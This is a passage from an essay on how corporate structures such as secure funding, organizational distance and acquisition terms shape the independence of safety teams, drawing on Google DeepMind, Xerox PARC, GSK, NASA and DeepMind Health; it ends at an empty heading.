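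In response, Google told Bloomberg that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending chips to its most important priorities. Several of the critics now run start-ups and have some reason to make working outside Google sound better. None of them described Google taking chips from a team because it had raised a safety concern. But their accounts show that a team can lose computing power for ordinary business reasons, so a cut made as punishment would be very hard to detect.

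Google's outside customers may have a firmer claim on its TPU chips than DeepMind does. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, industry analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than a fifth of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. They think Google's cloud unit has beaten DeepMind in the contest for computing power. The analysts are openly scornful of Google's AI strategy and wrote before Gemini 4 came out, but researchers have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many are frustrated by their limited access to TPUs while Google sells them to rivals.

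Anthropic can sue if Google breaks a contract to supply it with chips, while a research team inside Google that loses its chips can only complain to a manager. In this one respect, a lab may be better off as a company's customer than as its subsidiary.

### How far $1.5 billion a year would go

The $1.5 billion a year in Google's term sheet was a very large sum for AI research in 2018. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports May 2026 testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company spent only about $30 million on computing in 2017. By 2026, $1.5 billion would have covered only a few weeks of a leading lab's costs.

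| Cost | Amount | How long $1.5 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing, 2017 | About $30 million | 50 years |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19.2 billion | 29 days |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion in six months | 30 days |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 (expected) | $50 billion | 11 days |

The $50 billion includes the cost of running ChatGPT and other products for customers, which a pure research lab would not have to pay. TechSpot reports OpenAI's research and development spending, which is a fairer comparison, though it covers more than computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) takes its figure from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. By any of these measures, an independent DeepMind would have needed much more money to stay at the frontier,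 and Google would have been the obvious source.

A percentage would have kept pace with Alphabet's spending better than a fixed sum. In 2018, $1.5 billion was 6 percent of the roughly $25 billion Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment. For 2026 it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, and 6 percent of that would be about $11 billion. The Bell System's research fee worked this way, growing as people made more telephone calls.

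Labs without a parent company have to find money elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in that amount in the first half of 2026. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that the company has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Long contracts like these protect a lab from losing its chips, but they also commit it to bills that it can pay only by selling more or by persuading investors that it will. Both become harder if the lab holds back its best model.

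A guarantee could be much smaller if it covered only the people who test a model. Running dangerous-capability tests on a finished model normally costs far less than training it, so $1.5 billion a year would pay for a very large safety team. The founders wanted to protect the whole lab, including its expensive race to build AGI. Protecting only the budget of the staff responsible for raising safety objections is probably more realistic.

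### Fixed-term budgets at GSK

The British drug company GSK tried giving small teams a secure budget for a limited time. In 2008 it began dividing much of its early research among several dozen "discovery performance units", most with a few dozen scientists. Each unit wrote a three-year plan and received money to carry it out. An investment board that included outsiders judged the plans and later the results. GSK hoped the units would behave like small biotechnology companies, which must make choices quickly because their money will run out.

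A unit could choose which biological targets to pursue and drop an idea that was failing, but its three-year budget gave researchers the least protection at the end, when many of their results would be coming in. A team that found signs of liver damage in its best compound after six months had time to start on another, but a team that found them after 33 months had to report them just before the board decided whether to keep the team going.

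After the first cycle GSK closed some units, opened others and moved money between the rest. It ran the system for about a decade. Hal Barron, who took charge of research and development in 2018, then reorganised the work around genetics and the immune system and centralised more of the decisions. It is hard to say whether the units discovered better drugs, because a new medicine often takes more than ten years to reach patients and GSK changed many other things in that time.

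The units worked on early compounds, and GSK's senior committees decided which of these went into large trials. A unit could stop its own project, but this gave it no say over medicines GSK was already selling. Its budget protected its choice of research for up to three years, but GSK could end the whole arrangement when its leaders changed.

### NASA's separately funded engineers

NASA has come closer to testing whether separate funding helps people refuse a launch. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The accident investigation board found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources. The managers responsible for keeping the programme on schedule were therefore also funding the people who were supposed to tell them when safety required a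 delay.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the engineering requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. These powers were close to a veto, because a programme manager could not have flown a shuttle with a part that failed the requirements unless the authority agreed.

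NASA built something weaker, first giving the authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, NASA moved much of this work to the engineering departments at its space centres but kept it separate from the programmes' chain of command. An engineer who disagreed with a programme manager could appeal, level by level, to the administrator, who had the final say. In practice the engineers could delay a launch and force the administrator to decide personally.

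They did so in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight since the accident. Foam was still a danger, this time from small ramps on the outside of the fuel tank. At the final review the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the shuttle "no-go". Griffin overruled them, arguing that further delay would create other pressures later in the programme. The two men accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

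Scolese and O'Connor said no in writing to the head of the agency, on a launch he badly wanted, and kept their jobs. Scolese later became NASA's acting administrator, and O'Connor ran the safety office for another five years. There is probably no stronger documented example of safety autonomy, but even these two men did not have the power to stop the launch.

Charles Camarda, the head of engineering at the Johnson Space Center, fared worse, losing that post days before the same launch. By his own account, he had refused to give up his place on the team managing the mission. This is only his side of a personnel dispute, but it suggests that separate funding protects an objector less when their immediate superior can still move them to another job.

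The effect of the money is also hard to separate from everything else that had changed. Scolese and O'Connor had senior positions and a formal vote at the review, seven people had died three years earlier, and reporters and members of Congress were watching. NASA has no shareholders and sells no product, so Griffin had less to lose from a delay than the head of a company racing its competitors.

### Choosing research and stopping products

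Secure funding seems to protect a lab's choice of research better than its power over products. Bell Labs and GSK's units both had some freedom over what to study, within limits that the parent company set and could change. Their funding did not give researchers a right to decide what the company sold. At NASA, separate funding probably made it easier for engineers to object, but they also needed a formal role in the launch decision for their objections to delay anything.

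A safety team that has money but no say in release decisions can study a dangerous model thoroughly while the company sells it. If the team has a say but its funding is not secure, it may object once and then lack the people or chips to test the next model. Having both would most help a team whose work the parent company does not already value, but such a team is also the least likely to be offered both.

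Better evidence would come from following teams after they refuse. A company could record each request to delay a release, who made it and who decided. It could then compare the team's budget, staff and computing power over the next two years with those of similar teams that had not objected. If the objectors lost more, the company's promise of secure funding would be giving them little protection. If they lost no more than the other teams but still never delayed a release, the problem would be their lack of formal power.

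It would be useful to know how many chip-hours Google's safety reviewers asked for before each release and how many they received. DeepMind's accounts include neither figure, because the chips belong to other parts of Google.

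## Does distance from the product business protect judgement or remove influence?

Companies can also shield researchers from commercial pressure, such as worry about launch dates, by keeping them away from the people who sell the products. But those researchers may hear about a product too late to change it, and the managers who decide whether to sell it may not know them.

A lab can be distant from the product business in several ways. It may be physically far from headquarters. It may have a separate reporting line (the chain of managers who set its pay, tasks and budget), as researchers and marketers have from each other at drug companies such as Merck. Or its staff may lack access to information about the product teams' work. Companies often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one matters.

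### A laboratory 2,500 miles from headquarters

Jack Goldman, Xerox's chief scientist, founded PARC in 1970 to work on the office of the future. Xerox had its headquarters in Connecticut, and most of its copier engineers worked near Rochester, New York. George Pake, a physicist and the lab's first director, chose Palo Alto, next to Stanford, because he wanted to be close to a major university. The corporate research budget funded PARC, so no product division could cancel a project it disliked. Pake reportedly warned Xerox to expect nothing of commercial value for five years.

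The researchers had a lot of freedom. When they wanted a PDP-10, a popular computer from Digital Equipment Corporation, Xerox objected because it had just bought a competing computer maker, so the researchers built their own copy. In 1973 Charles Thacker, Butler Lampson and their colleagues finished the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse, a screen that could display a page as it would look in print, and a network connection to other Altos. Xerox made between 1,500 and 2,000 of them, mainly for its own offices.

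PARC could not get Xerox to sell its Alto computer. In the mid-1970s, the Alto's supporters proposed a version for ordinary offices, but Xerox chose a simpler word processor from its office products division in Dallas (Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander, *Fumbling the Future*, 1988). The Dallas managers had their own machine to defend and a place in the company's product planning, while PARC's researchers were outsiders with an expensive idea. Xerox launched a successor to the Alto, the Star, in 1981. Each workstation cost about $16,600, and an office also needed a printer and servers. Four months later, IBM released its first personal computer at a fraction of the price.

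The laser printer did much better. Gary Starkweather had the idea while working at Xerox's research centre near Rochester, where his manager thought lasers were impractical and told him to drop it. He transferred to PARC in early 1971 and had a working printer by the end of the year. Xerox launched a commercial version, the 9700, in 1977, and it earned the company billions of dollars.

Starkweather needed distance to build the printer, but Xerox nearly chose a different technology for its product. In 1985 Goldman told Tekla Perry and Paul Wallich of the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that, about a week before the decision, he saw that the managers responsible were leaning towards a rival design. He commandeered a company plane, took the heads of planning and marketing to Palo Alto to see the laser printer, and had them back in time for the meeting.

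Goldman's flight helped, but the printer was much easier for Xerox to sell than the Alto. It used the insides of a Xerox copier, the existing sales force could sell it, and customers could pay by the page as they did for copies. The Alto needed new customers, new salespeople and a new way of charging. PARC was equally distant from the product business in both cases, so distance alone cannot explain why only the printer succeeded.

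### The demonstrations for Apple

In 1979 Xerox's investment arm bought 100,000 shares in Apple, then a private company, for about $1 million. As part of the deal, Apple's staff were allowed to see PARC's work. Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, visited the lab that December and saw a limited demonstration. He wanted to see more and soon returned with a group of engineers.

Adele Goldberg, who helped create PARC's Smalltalk programming system, did not want to show it to Steve Jobs and his Apple team. In the 1996 television documentary *Triumph of the Nerds*, she recalled telling Xerox executives that they were about to "give away the kitchen sink". She said she would give the demonstration only if they ordered her to, because it would then be their responsibility, so they ordered her to.

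Other participants remember the visits differently. Larry Tesler, who gave part of the demonstration, was delighted by the visitors' questions and thought they understood the technology better after an hour than Xerox's executives did after years. He joined Apple in 1980. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, insisted that Apple had been planning graphical computers before Jobs saw PARC. In *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), his history of the lab, Michael Hiltzik found that the participants could not even agree on who had been in the room. Goldberg's objection and her superiors' order are among the better-established parts of the story.

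Goldberg objected to demonstrating Smalltalk because she thought Xerox was giving a competitor its best ideas. Nobody suggested that Smalltalk could hurt anyone, but a researcher who objected on safety grounds could easily end up in her position. She knew the technology far better than the executives did, and she worked across the country from them on a budget that no product division controlled. She still had no right to refuse. She could only advise, and delay the demonstration until somebody senior took responsibility for it.

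The executives also had a reason to overrule her. They were weighing an investment in Apple, which they understood, against software they did not understand. Their shares were worth about $17.6 million when Apple went public a year later, though that was little compared with what Apple eventually earned from graphical computers.

Goldberg kept her job, and in 1988 she became head of ParcPlace Systems, a company that Xerox spun off to sell Smalltalk. She could therefore object to the demonstration without losing her position, but she had no power to stop it, and safety autonomy requires both that protection and that power.

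### What happened to the projects that left

Many other PARC researchers took their ideas elsewhere. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking system, founded 3Com in 1979. John Warnock and Charles Geschke founded Adobe in 1982 after Xerox declined to make their language for describing printed pages an open standard.

The business scholar Henry Chesbrough followed 35 technology projects that left Xerox's labs and published the results in several works, including *Open Innovation* (2003). In most cases, Xerox had already stopped funding the project and was content to let the researchers leave. Most of the resulting ventures failed, but the combined market value of the successful ones that were publicly traded grew to twice Xerox's own.

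That comparison makes Xerox look more foolish than it was. Technology shares were very expensive in the late 1990s, and companies like Adobe owed much of their value to decisions they made after leaving Xerox. Chesbrough argues that Xerox judged the projects sensibly by the standards of the copier business. The successful projects had to find a different way to make money, and might never have found it inside Xerox. He also found that ventures in which Xerox kept a larger stake tended to grow more slowly.

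His study measures lost sales, so it offers little direct evidence about safety. But it suggests that Xerox's managers judged PARC's work by how well it fitted the existing business, and a warning may fit that business even less well than an invention. A researcher with a promising invention could at least take it to investors, but no investor would have funded a safety objection that Xerox did not want to hear.

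Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002 and told it to find outside customers as well. In April 2023, after 53 years as the lab's owner, Xerox donated it to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, but kept most of PARC's patents.

### Google's first review team

Google has repeatedly moved its safety reviewers within the company. In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, it set up a team called Responsible Innovation, or RESIN, to check projects against its AI Principles. The team had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, as Dave (2024) reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*.

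RESIN stopped the release of image generators and voice-synthesis software that people could have used to make deepfakes. No other Google review team has such a clear public record of blocking the release of AI products. But most teams could choose whether to consult RESIN, whereas every project had to undergo a privacy review. A product manager who expected RESIN to refuse a project could therefore often avoid the refusal by not consulting the team.

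In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance office of its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Google said this would make governance more centralised. Some members of the team feared they would spend more time protecting Google and less protecting its users. RESIN's refusals of the deepfake tools may predate this move, so they are not evidence of how much power it had afterwards.

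RESIN's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left the role in January 2024, and Google broke up the team. About 90 percent of the staff moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and is also part of global affairs. That would have left about three people in the compliance office. Nobody appears to have been laid off. A spokesperson told Dave that the change put the team at the centre of Google's safety work, but would not say who would review AI projects in future, and some of the staff did not know.

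By then RESIN's reviewers, who had a record of stopping releases, were no longer responsible for Google's most advanced models. When Google merged DeepMind with Brain in 2023, ethical review of those models, including Gemini, passed to DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council.

### Into DeepMind and out again

In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Pichai told staff that the responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety. He expected the changes to clarify who was accountable for what and to help model builders learn from the people who tested and used the models. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features.

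A good argument for putting safety staff near the engineers is that they can prepare tests earlier. A tester who attends development meetings might hear in June that the next model will be able to run programs by itself, and have a test ready by August. A tester in another division may not learn about the new ability until the model is finished. But working closely with engineers can also make safety staff feel responsible for meeting the launch date, and Pichai announced the transfer in a note about simplifying Google's structure and moving faster.

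In August 2026 Google announced a transfer in the opposite direction. About 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to global affairs in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. The Wall Street Journal broke the story after reviewing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether they would help someone make a weapon. It also studies how chatbots affect users, including their mental health.

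| Date | Who moved | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Most of RESIN's 30 or so staff | Compliance office, in global affairs | Trust and safety, also in global affairs |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google's research division | DeepMind |
| September 2026 | About 90 AI responsibility staff | DeepMind | Global affairs |

Staff told their managers that the latest move would make them less independent and give them less insight into the Gemini developers' work. They feared that they might then not know which research questions to ask, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concern about the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Some staff asked to join research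 groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on its models and products. This 2026 aim differed from the one in 2024, when Google wanted these specialists close to the models. Both aims are reasonable, and a company may need to try more than one arrangement. But if some of the 90 had arrived in DeepMind in April 2024, they had less than two and a half years to build working relationships there before Google moved them out.

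### What the new managers want

The transfer could make the team more independent of the people who launch Gemini. At DeepMind, its managers ultimately answered to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for the model's progress. Global affairs doesn't have to ship a model by a certain date. Its lawyers and policy staff may also take an embarrassing accident more seriously than an engineering manager would, because they would have to explain it to a government.

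But global affairs has commercial interests too. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with a chatbot make some lonely users more isolated, while Google's lobbyists are telling lawmakers that a new child-safety law is unnecessary. A manager could ask for another six months of research, or move the researchers to a less awkward subject, without having to suppress the finding. RESIN's staff had a similar worry in 2022.

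How much influence the team keeps will depend on its formal role in release decisions. If DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves new models, must wait for the team's results, the team could delay a launch whichever division it sits in. If the forum can approve a model without those results, the team will need allies in DeepMind, and the move has made them harder to keep.

Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the team will still have access to DeepMind's computing resources, and that groups working on model behaviour, privacy and security will remain in the lab. The article is an unsigned summary, so it is weak evidence. If it is correct, the team can still run its tests and DeepMind still has its own safety specialists. But the team also needs to know what to test for, and access to computing resources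 doesn't provide that knowledge.

On 30 September, a few weeks after the planned date of the transfer, Google announced that it was withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it limited access because of safety concerns. This was a bigger sacrifice than delaying Deep Think in 2025, and it shows that Google was still willing to hold back a model after announcing the reorganisation. But nothing public connects the 90 people to the decision, and if the team worked on Argon at all, it had probably done much of that work while still in DeepMind.

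### Rules on publishing research

Distance can also keep a lab's findings from people outside the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) recounts that DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily reported in *Gemini Above All* that researchers could not publish some papers at all, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini.

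The rules were mainly meant to protect Google's lead over its competitors, but they may have affected some safety findings. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Security flaws are a safety problem, unlike a poor score on a mathematics test. The Financial Times described one of the blocked papers as revealing vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the lab does not block papers about security flaws, but publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

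DeepMind continued to publish safety research. Google lists several papers from 2025, including a method for measuring how much AI could help with each stage of a cyberattack, a plan for building AGI safely and a study of the risks from large networks of AI agents. Most of this work concerns test methods or future dangers. It would embarrass Google less than a paper on a serious fault in the current version of Gemini, so we cannot infer from it how DeepMind would treat such a paper.

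Even a temporary delay in publishing can matter when models change so quickly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 that November. If a researcher had found a fault in Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after its release and waited six months to publish, outsiders would have had about a month to act on the finding before Gemini 3 arrived. Separately, Nolan notes that Google's overdue public report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks after the model and was only six pages long.

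A researcher can still warn managers inside Google, but all of this makes it harder to win support outside the company if those managers ignore the warning.

### Telling the kinds of distance apart

Physical distance probably matters less than the PARC story makes it seem. Thomas Allen studied engineers at several organisations in the 1960s and 1970s and found that they rarely had weekly technical discussions with colleagues whose desks were more than about 50 metres away. By that standard, someone in the next building can be nearly as cut off as someone across the country. Email and video calls have changed this somewhat, but people still hear a lot of news in corridors.

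Decision-making power can also move to another place when the staff do not. Since the leadership change that Constantin (2026) describes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, safety researchers in London have been farther from the person who runs the lab. The transfer of the 90 staff changed their managers, but accounts of it do not mention a change of offices.

| Case | Kind of distance it mainly tests | What else could explain the result |
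|---|---|---|
| Alto | Physical distance and reporting line together | High cost; a competing product from Dallas |
| Laser printer | Physical distance and a change of manager | It suited the copier business |
| Apple demonstrations | Reporting line | Xerox's investment in Apple |
| Break-up of RESIN, 2024 | Reporting line | Its leader's departure; the loss of Gemini reviews |
| Transfer into DeepMind, 2024 | Access to information, with a new reporting line | A wider reorganisation of Google |
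| Transfer out of DeepMind, 2026 | Reporting line, and perhaps access | A new head of DeepMind |
| Publication rules, 2025 | Outsiders' access to information | Stronger competition |

The PARC cases suggest that distance from the product business protects researchers while they develop an idea but reduces their influence when the company makes a decision. Starkweather could build his printer only after leaving Rochester, but the lab then needed Goldman to bring the decision-makers to Palo Alto. A safety team may need both managers who don't depend on the product launch and a guaranteed place at the meeting that approves it.

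Google could test this with the staff it has just separated. For each new model, it could record every serious concern that the transferred team and the safety teams still in DeepMind raised, when they raised it and whether anything changed as a result. Suppose that before September developers acted on six in ten concerns from each group, and that a year later they act on three in ten from the transferred team and five in ten from the teams that stayed. Both groups would have lost influence, but the share of concerns acted on would have fallen by two in ten more for the transferred team. That difference would estimate the influence lost through the move, but only roughly, because the teams study different risks and some concerns are much harder to fix than others.

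A better comparison would have two teams look for the same dangers in the same model, with an inside team reporting to the head of DeepMind and an outside team reporting to global affairs. Both would see the same documents and attend the same meetings. If they found the same faults but developers ignored the outside team more often, its reporting line would be reducing its influence. If the outside team reported serious faults that the inside team had noticed and played down, distance would be protecting its judgement. Google could then repeat the test, giving the outside team less information, to see how many faults it missed.

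## Do safeguards written into an acquisition last?

Google could move its safety teams between divisions because it had given no one outside the company a right to object. A lab's founders can ask for outsiders to have that right before they sell the lab. After the sale, the parent controls almost everyone inside the lab, so a safeguard in the sale terms is most secure if someone outside can sue to enforce it.

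### What DeepMind's founders won in 2014

When Google bought DeepMind, the founders secured promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology. Neither company has published the wording of either promise.

The fullest account of the first promise comes from Hodson, who spoke to a source familiar with the deal. The source said that the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the purchase. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, once created, under the control of an Ethics Board. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the contract, so the evidence for the most ambitious safeguard in the sale is one anonymous description, published five years after the sale.

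If the description is accurate, the Ethics Board had more formal power than any of the councils that advise DeepMind today. Its weakness was probably enforcement. If only Google and DeepMind were parties to the contract, DeepMind would have had to sue its owner to enforce it, and from 24 January 2014 directors Google had appointed would have made that decision.

In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 offers a way around this by letting a contract give an outsider the right to enforce it. Once the outsider has accepted that right, the parties usually need the outsider's consent to take it away. The founders, or the board's outside members, could have held such a right personally, but nobody has said publicly whether they did.

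A founder with that right would still have had financial reasons not to sue Google, which owed the founders money. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's stock from the sale was worth about £100 million. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the date when the founders could leave with their full payment by two years.

The agreement also depended on someone deciding that AGI had arrived. Each new Gemini model can do somewhat more than the last, and no release is obviously the first to count as AGI. If Google and the founders disagreed about whether a model qualified, Google could keep selling it as an ordinary product while they argued.

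Accounts differ over whether the Ethics Board continued after its one known meeting, in 2015. The founders later spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind, which suggests that they did not feel secure. They would have needed one much less if a contract already gave them firm control of AGI.

### The weapons promise

Hassabis was more open about the military ban. In 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that the terms of the sale barred anyone from using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. A ban that broad would rule out software that schedules an army's lorry repairs as well as software that picks targets.

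Google's AI Principles of June 2018, which followed the protests over Project Maven, prohibited less than the 2014 DeepMind term. Google pledged not to build weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people, and not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms. In the same announcement, Pichai said Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. But the pledge was public and applied to the whole company, unlike the 2014 term, which was private and covered only DeepMind.

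The 2018 pledge also suited Google's business, because Google was giving up the fairly small Maven contract to protect a very large advertising business. Peter Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, pointed out that Google relies on gathering huge amounts of personal data and needs people to trust it. Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* quotes him saying that letting the contract expire was fundamental to that business model.

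A month later, DeepMind and its three founders signed the Future of Life Institute's public pledge never to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge also had no means of enforcement.

Over the next few years Google's cloud unit began to win more government customers. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that Nolan values at about $1.2 billion. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about one in twenty, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to cut off military users and set up a new oversight body. TIME reported on the letter that August and wrote that Google had replied that it complied with its AI Principles. Google's defense therefore relied on its 2018 principles, which were narrower than the terms of the sale.

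By then DeepMind had merged with Brain, which also made it hard to say what the 2014 ban covered. The ban applied to Gemini, Google's main AI product, if everything the combined lab made counted as DeepMind's technology. If only the old lab's inventions counted, it applied to very little that anyone still wanted to buy.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build, which had succeeded the 2014 promise. Hassabis, who had helped win that promise, wrote the announcement with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In place of the list, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights.

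Google made the pledge in 2018 to reassure people about what it would do when military work became attractive, and it dropped the pledge when that happened. The argument for dropping it is worth considering, because Russia had since launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a lab that refuses to help any army may leave democracies with worse tools than their enemies. Fourteen months after dropping the pledge, Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon.

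In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner writes that before that agreement he had asked many senior people to help defend the lab's commitment against autonomous weapons, and nearly all declined. When a promise isn't legally enforceable, the people who want to keep it have to find someone powerful who will risk conflict with the company.

### DeepMind Health's panel

DeepMind created another safeguard itself. In February 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health and announced a panel of outsiders to oversee it. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses when a patient showed signs of sudden kidney damage. At the time, Streams used a standard National Health Service formula rather than AI. For testing, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had transferred identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to DeepMind in late 2015.

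Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the nine-member panel. The other members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who campaigns for safer hospitals. Suleyman chose them all himself and wrote that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us".

The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its members' unusual freedom. They signed no secrecy agreements, could talk freely to reporters, and hired their own experts without asking DeepMind's permission. Their only duty was to publish an annual report. They spent £59,315 against a budget of £50,000, and DeepMind agreed to increase the budget. The amount they spent was only about 0.03 percent of DeepMind's staff costs in 2017. Hetan Shah, the head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies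 handling sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

The panel's power was purely advisory. It could embarrass DeepMind in public, but it had no right to stop Streams or block a contract.

The panel's first report was mostly favourable. A security firm hired by the panel found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one moderate. A lawyer found that DeepMind had acted only on the Royal Free's behalf and had not broken its contract. But the panel criticised the original data agreement as unclear and asked DeepMind to publish all its future contracts with public bodies.

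That same week, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it handed over the records. The campaign group medConfidential accused the panel of avoiding criticism by not looking at what DeepMind had done wrong. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that panel members seemed unsure how DeepMind was using AI on patients' data, despite their special access.

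Mike Bracken, who had led the British government's digital service, quit the panel in December 2017. According to Hodson, he thought it was more for show than real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and people familiar with the exchange said Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert defended the panel, saying that its members could speak more freely than directors, who must keep company secrets.

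Both men had a point. A director could have voted against a project, but probably could not have published the reasons. Huppert's panel could publish whatever it learned. In response, DeepMind had put more hospital contracts online and greatly expanded its work with patients by 2018. But DeepMind was willing to make these changes, and the panel never faced a case in which DeepMind badly wanted to release something the panel thought unsafe.

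### The panel's warning and its closure

In its second report, published in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo what the current one had agreed. Many of the unit's commitments went further than the law required, and the panel asked, "could this all be ended?" It urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet, and the weakness it had identified led to the panel's own end a few months later.

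Huppert also worried that Alphabet might eventually push DeepMind to use its access to data to make monopoly profits, according to Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*. He wanted DeepMind to commit to making either no profit or a reasonable one.

The same report shows that the panel was becoming more dependent on DeepMind. Members had been unpaid, which kept out people who could not afford to work for free. They would now receive £6,157 a year. They also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI, then Suleyman, would have the final say on new members.

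DeepMind welcomed the report. King (2018), who led DeepMind's health work, wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that "pioneering technology should be matched with pioneering oversight".

On 13 November 2018, five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, which had created its own health division days before. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, called the move "a major milestone" and said it would help the app reach patients around the world. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. The research projects on eye disease and breast cancer stayed at DeepMind.

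Suleyman wrote in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. Sam Smith of medConfidential told The Verge (2018) that DeepMind had firmly promised not to give data to Google, but that this did not stop Alphabet from giving Google all of DeepMind Health. The promise covered DeepMind's conduct as a separate company, but Alphabet could decide to end that separation.

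Google also closed the panel, which it thought was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. That was a reasonable objection to a panel of British experts, but Google could have added members from other countries. To critics, Google appeared to be getting rid of a watchdog that had just asked an awkward question.

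Google's older complaint that outside overseers have their own motives partly applies to this panel. Its members had reputations to protect, and after campaigners called them too soft, they had some reason to sound tougher. But they had published their outside interests and, unlike Musk, had no rival AI company to promote. Their reports praise DeepMind at least as often as they criticise it.

### The hospitals' contracts

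The hospitals had a stronger position than the panel because they had contracts. DeepMind told MIT Technology Review that those contracts and their strict rules on data were still in force (*Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*). It told Hodson that the contracts would move to Google only with each hospital's consent. The Information Commissioner also expected the Royal Free's data safeguards to stay in place.

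Getting the hospitals' consent took time. DeepMind (2019) announced on 18 September, ten months after the original news, that its health team had officially joined Google. Most of the hospitals signed new agreements with Google, but the trust that ran Yeovil's hospital chose not to. Google needed the hospitals' signatures but not the panel's, even though the panel had been better informed about DeepMind's work than any one hospital.

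A contract over data did not give the hospitals control of the product. Google announced in 2021 that it was shutting Streams down.

### Roche and Genentech

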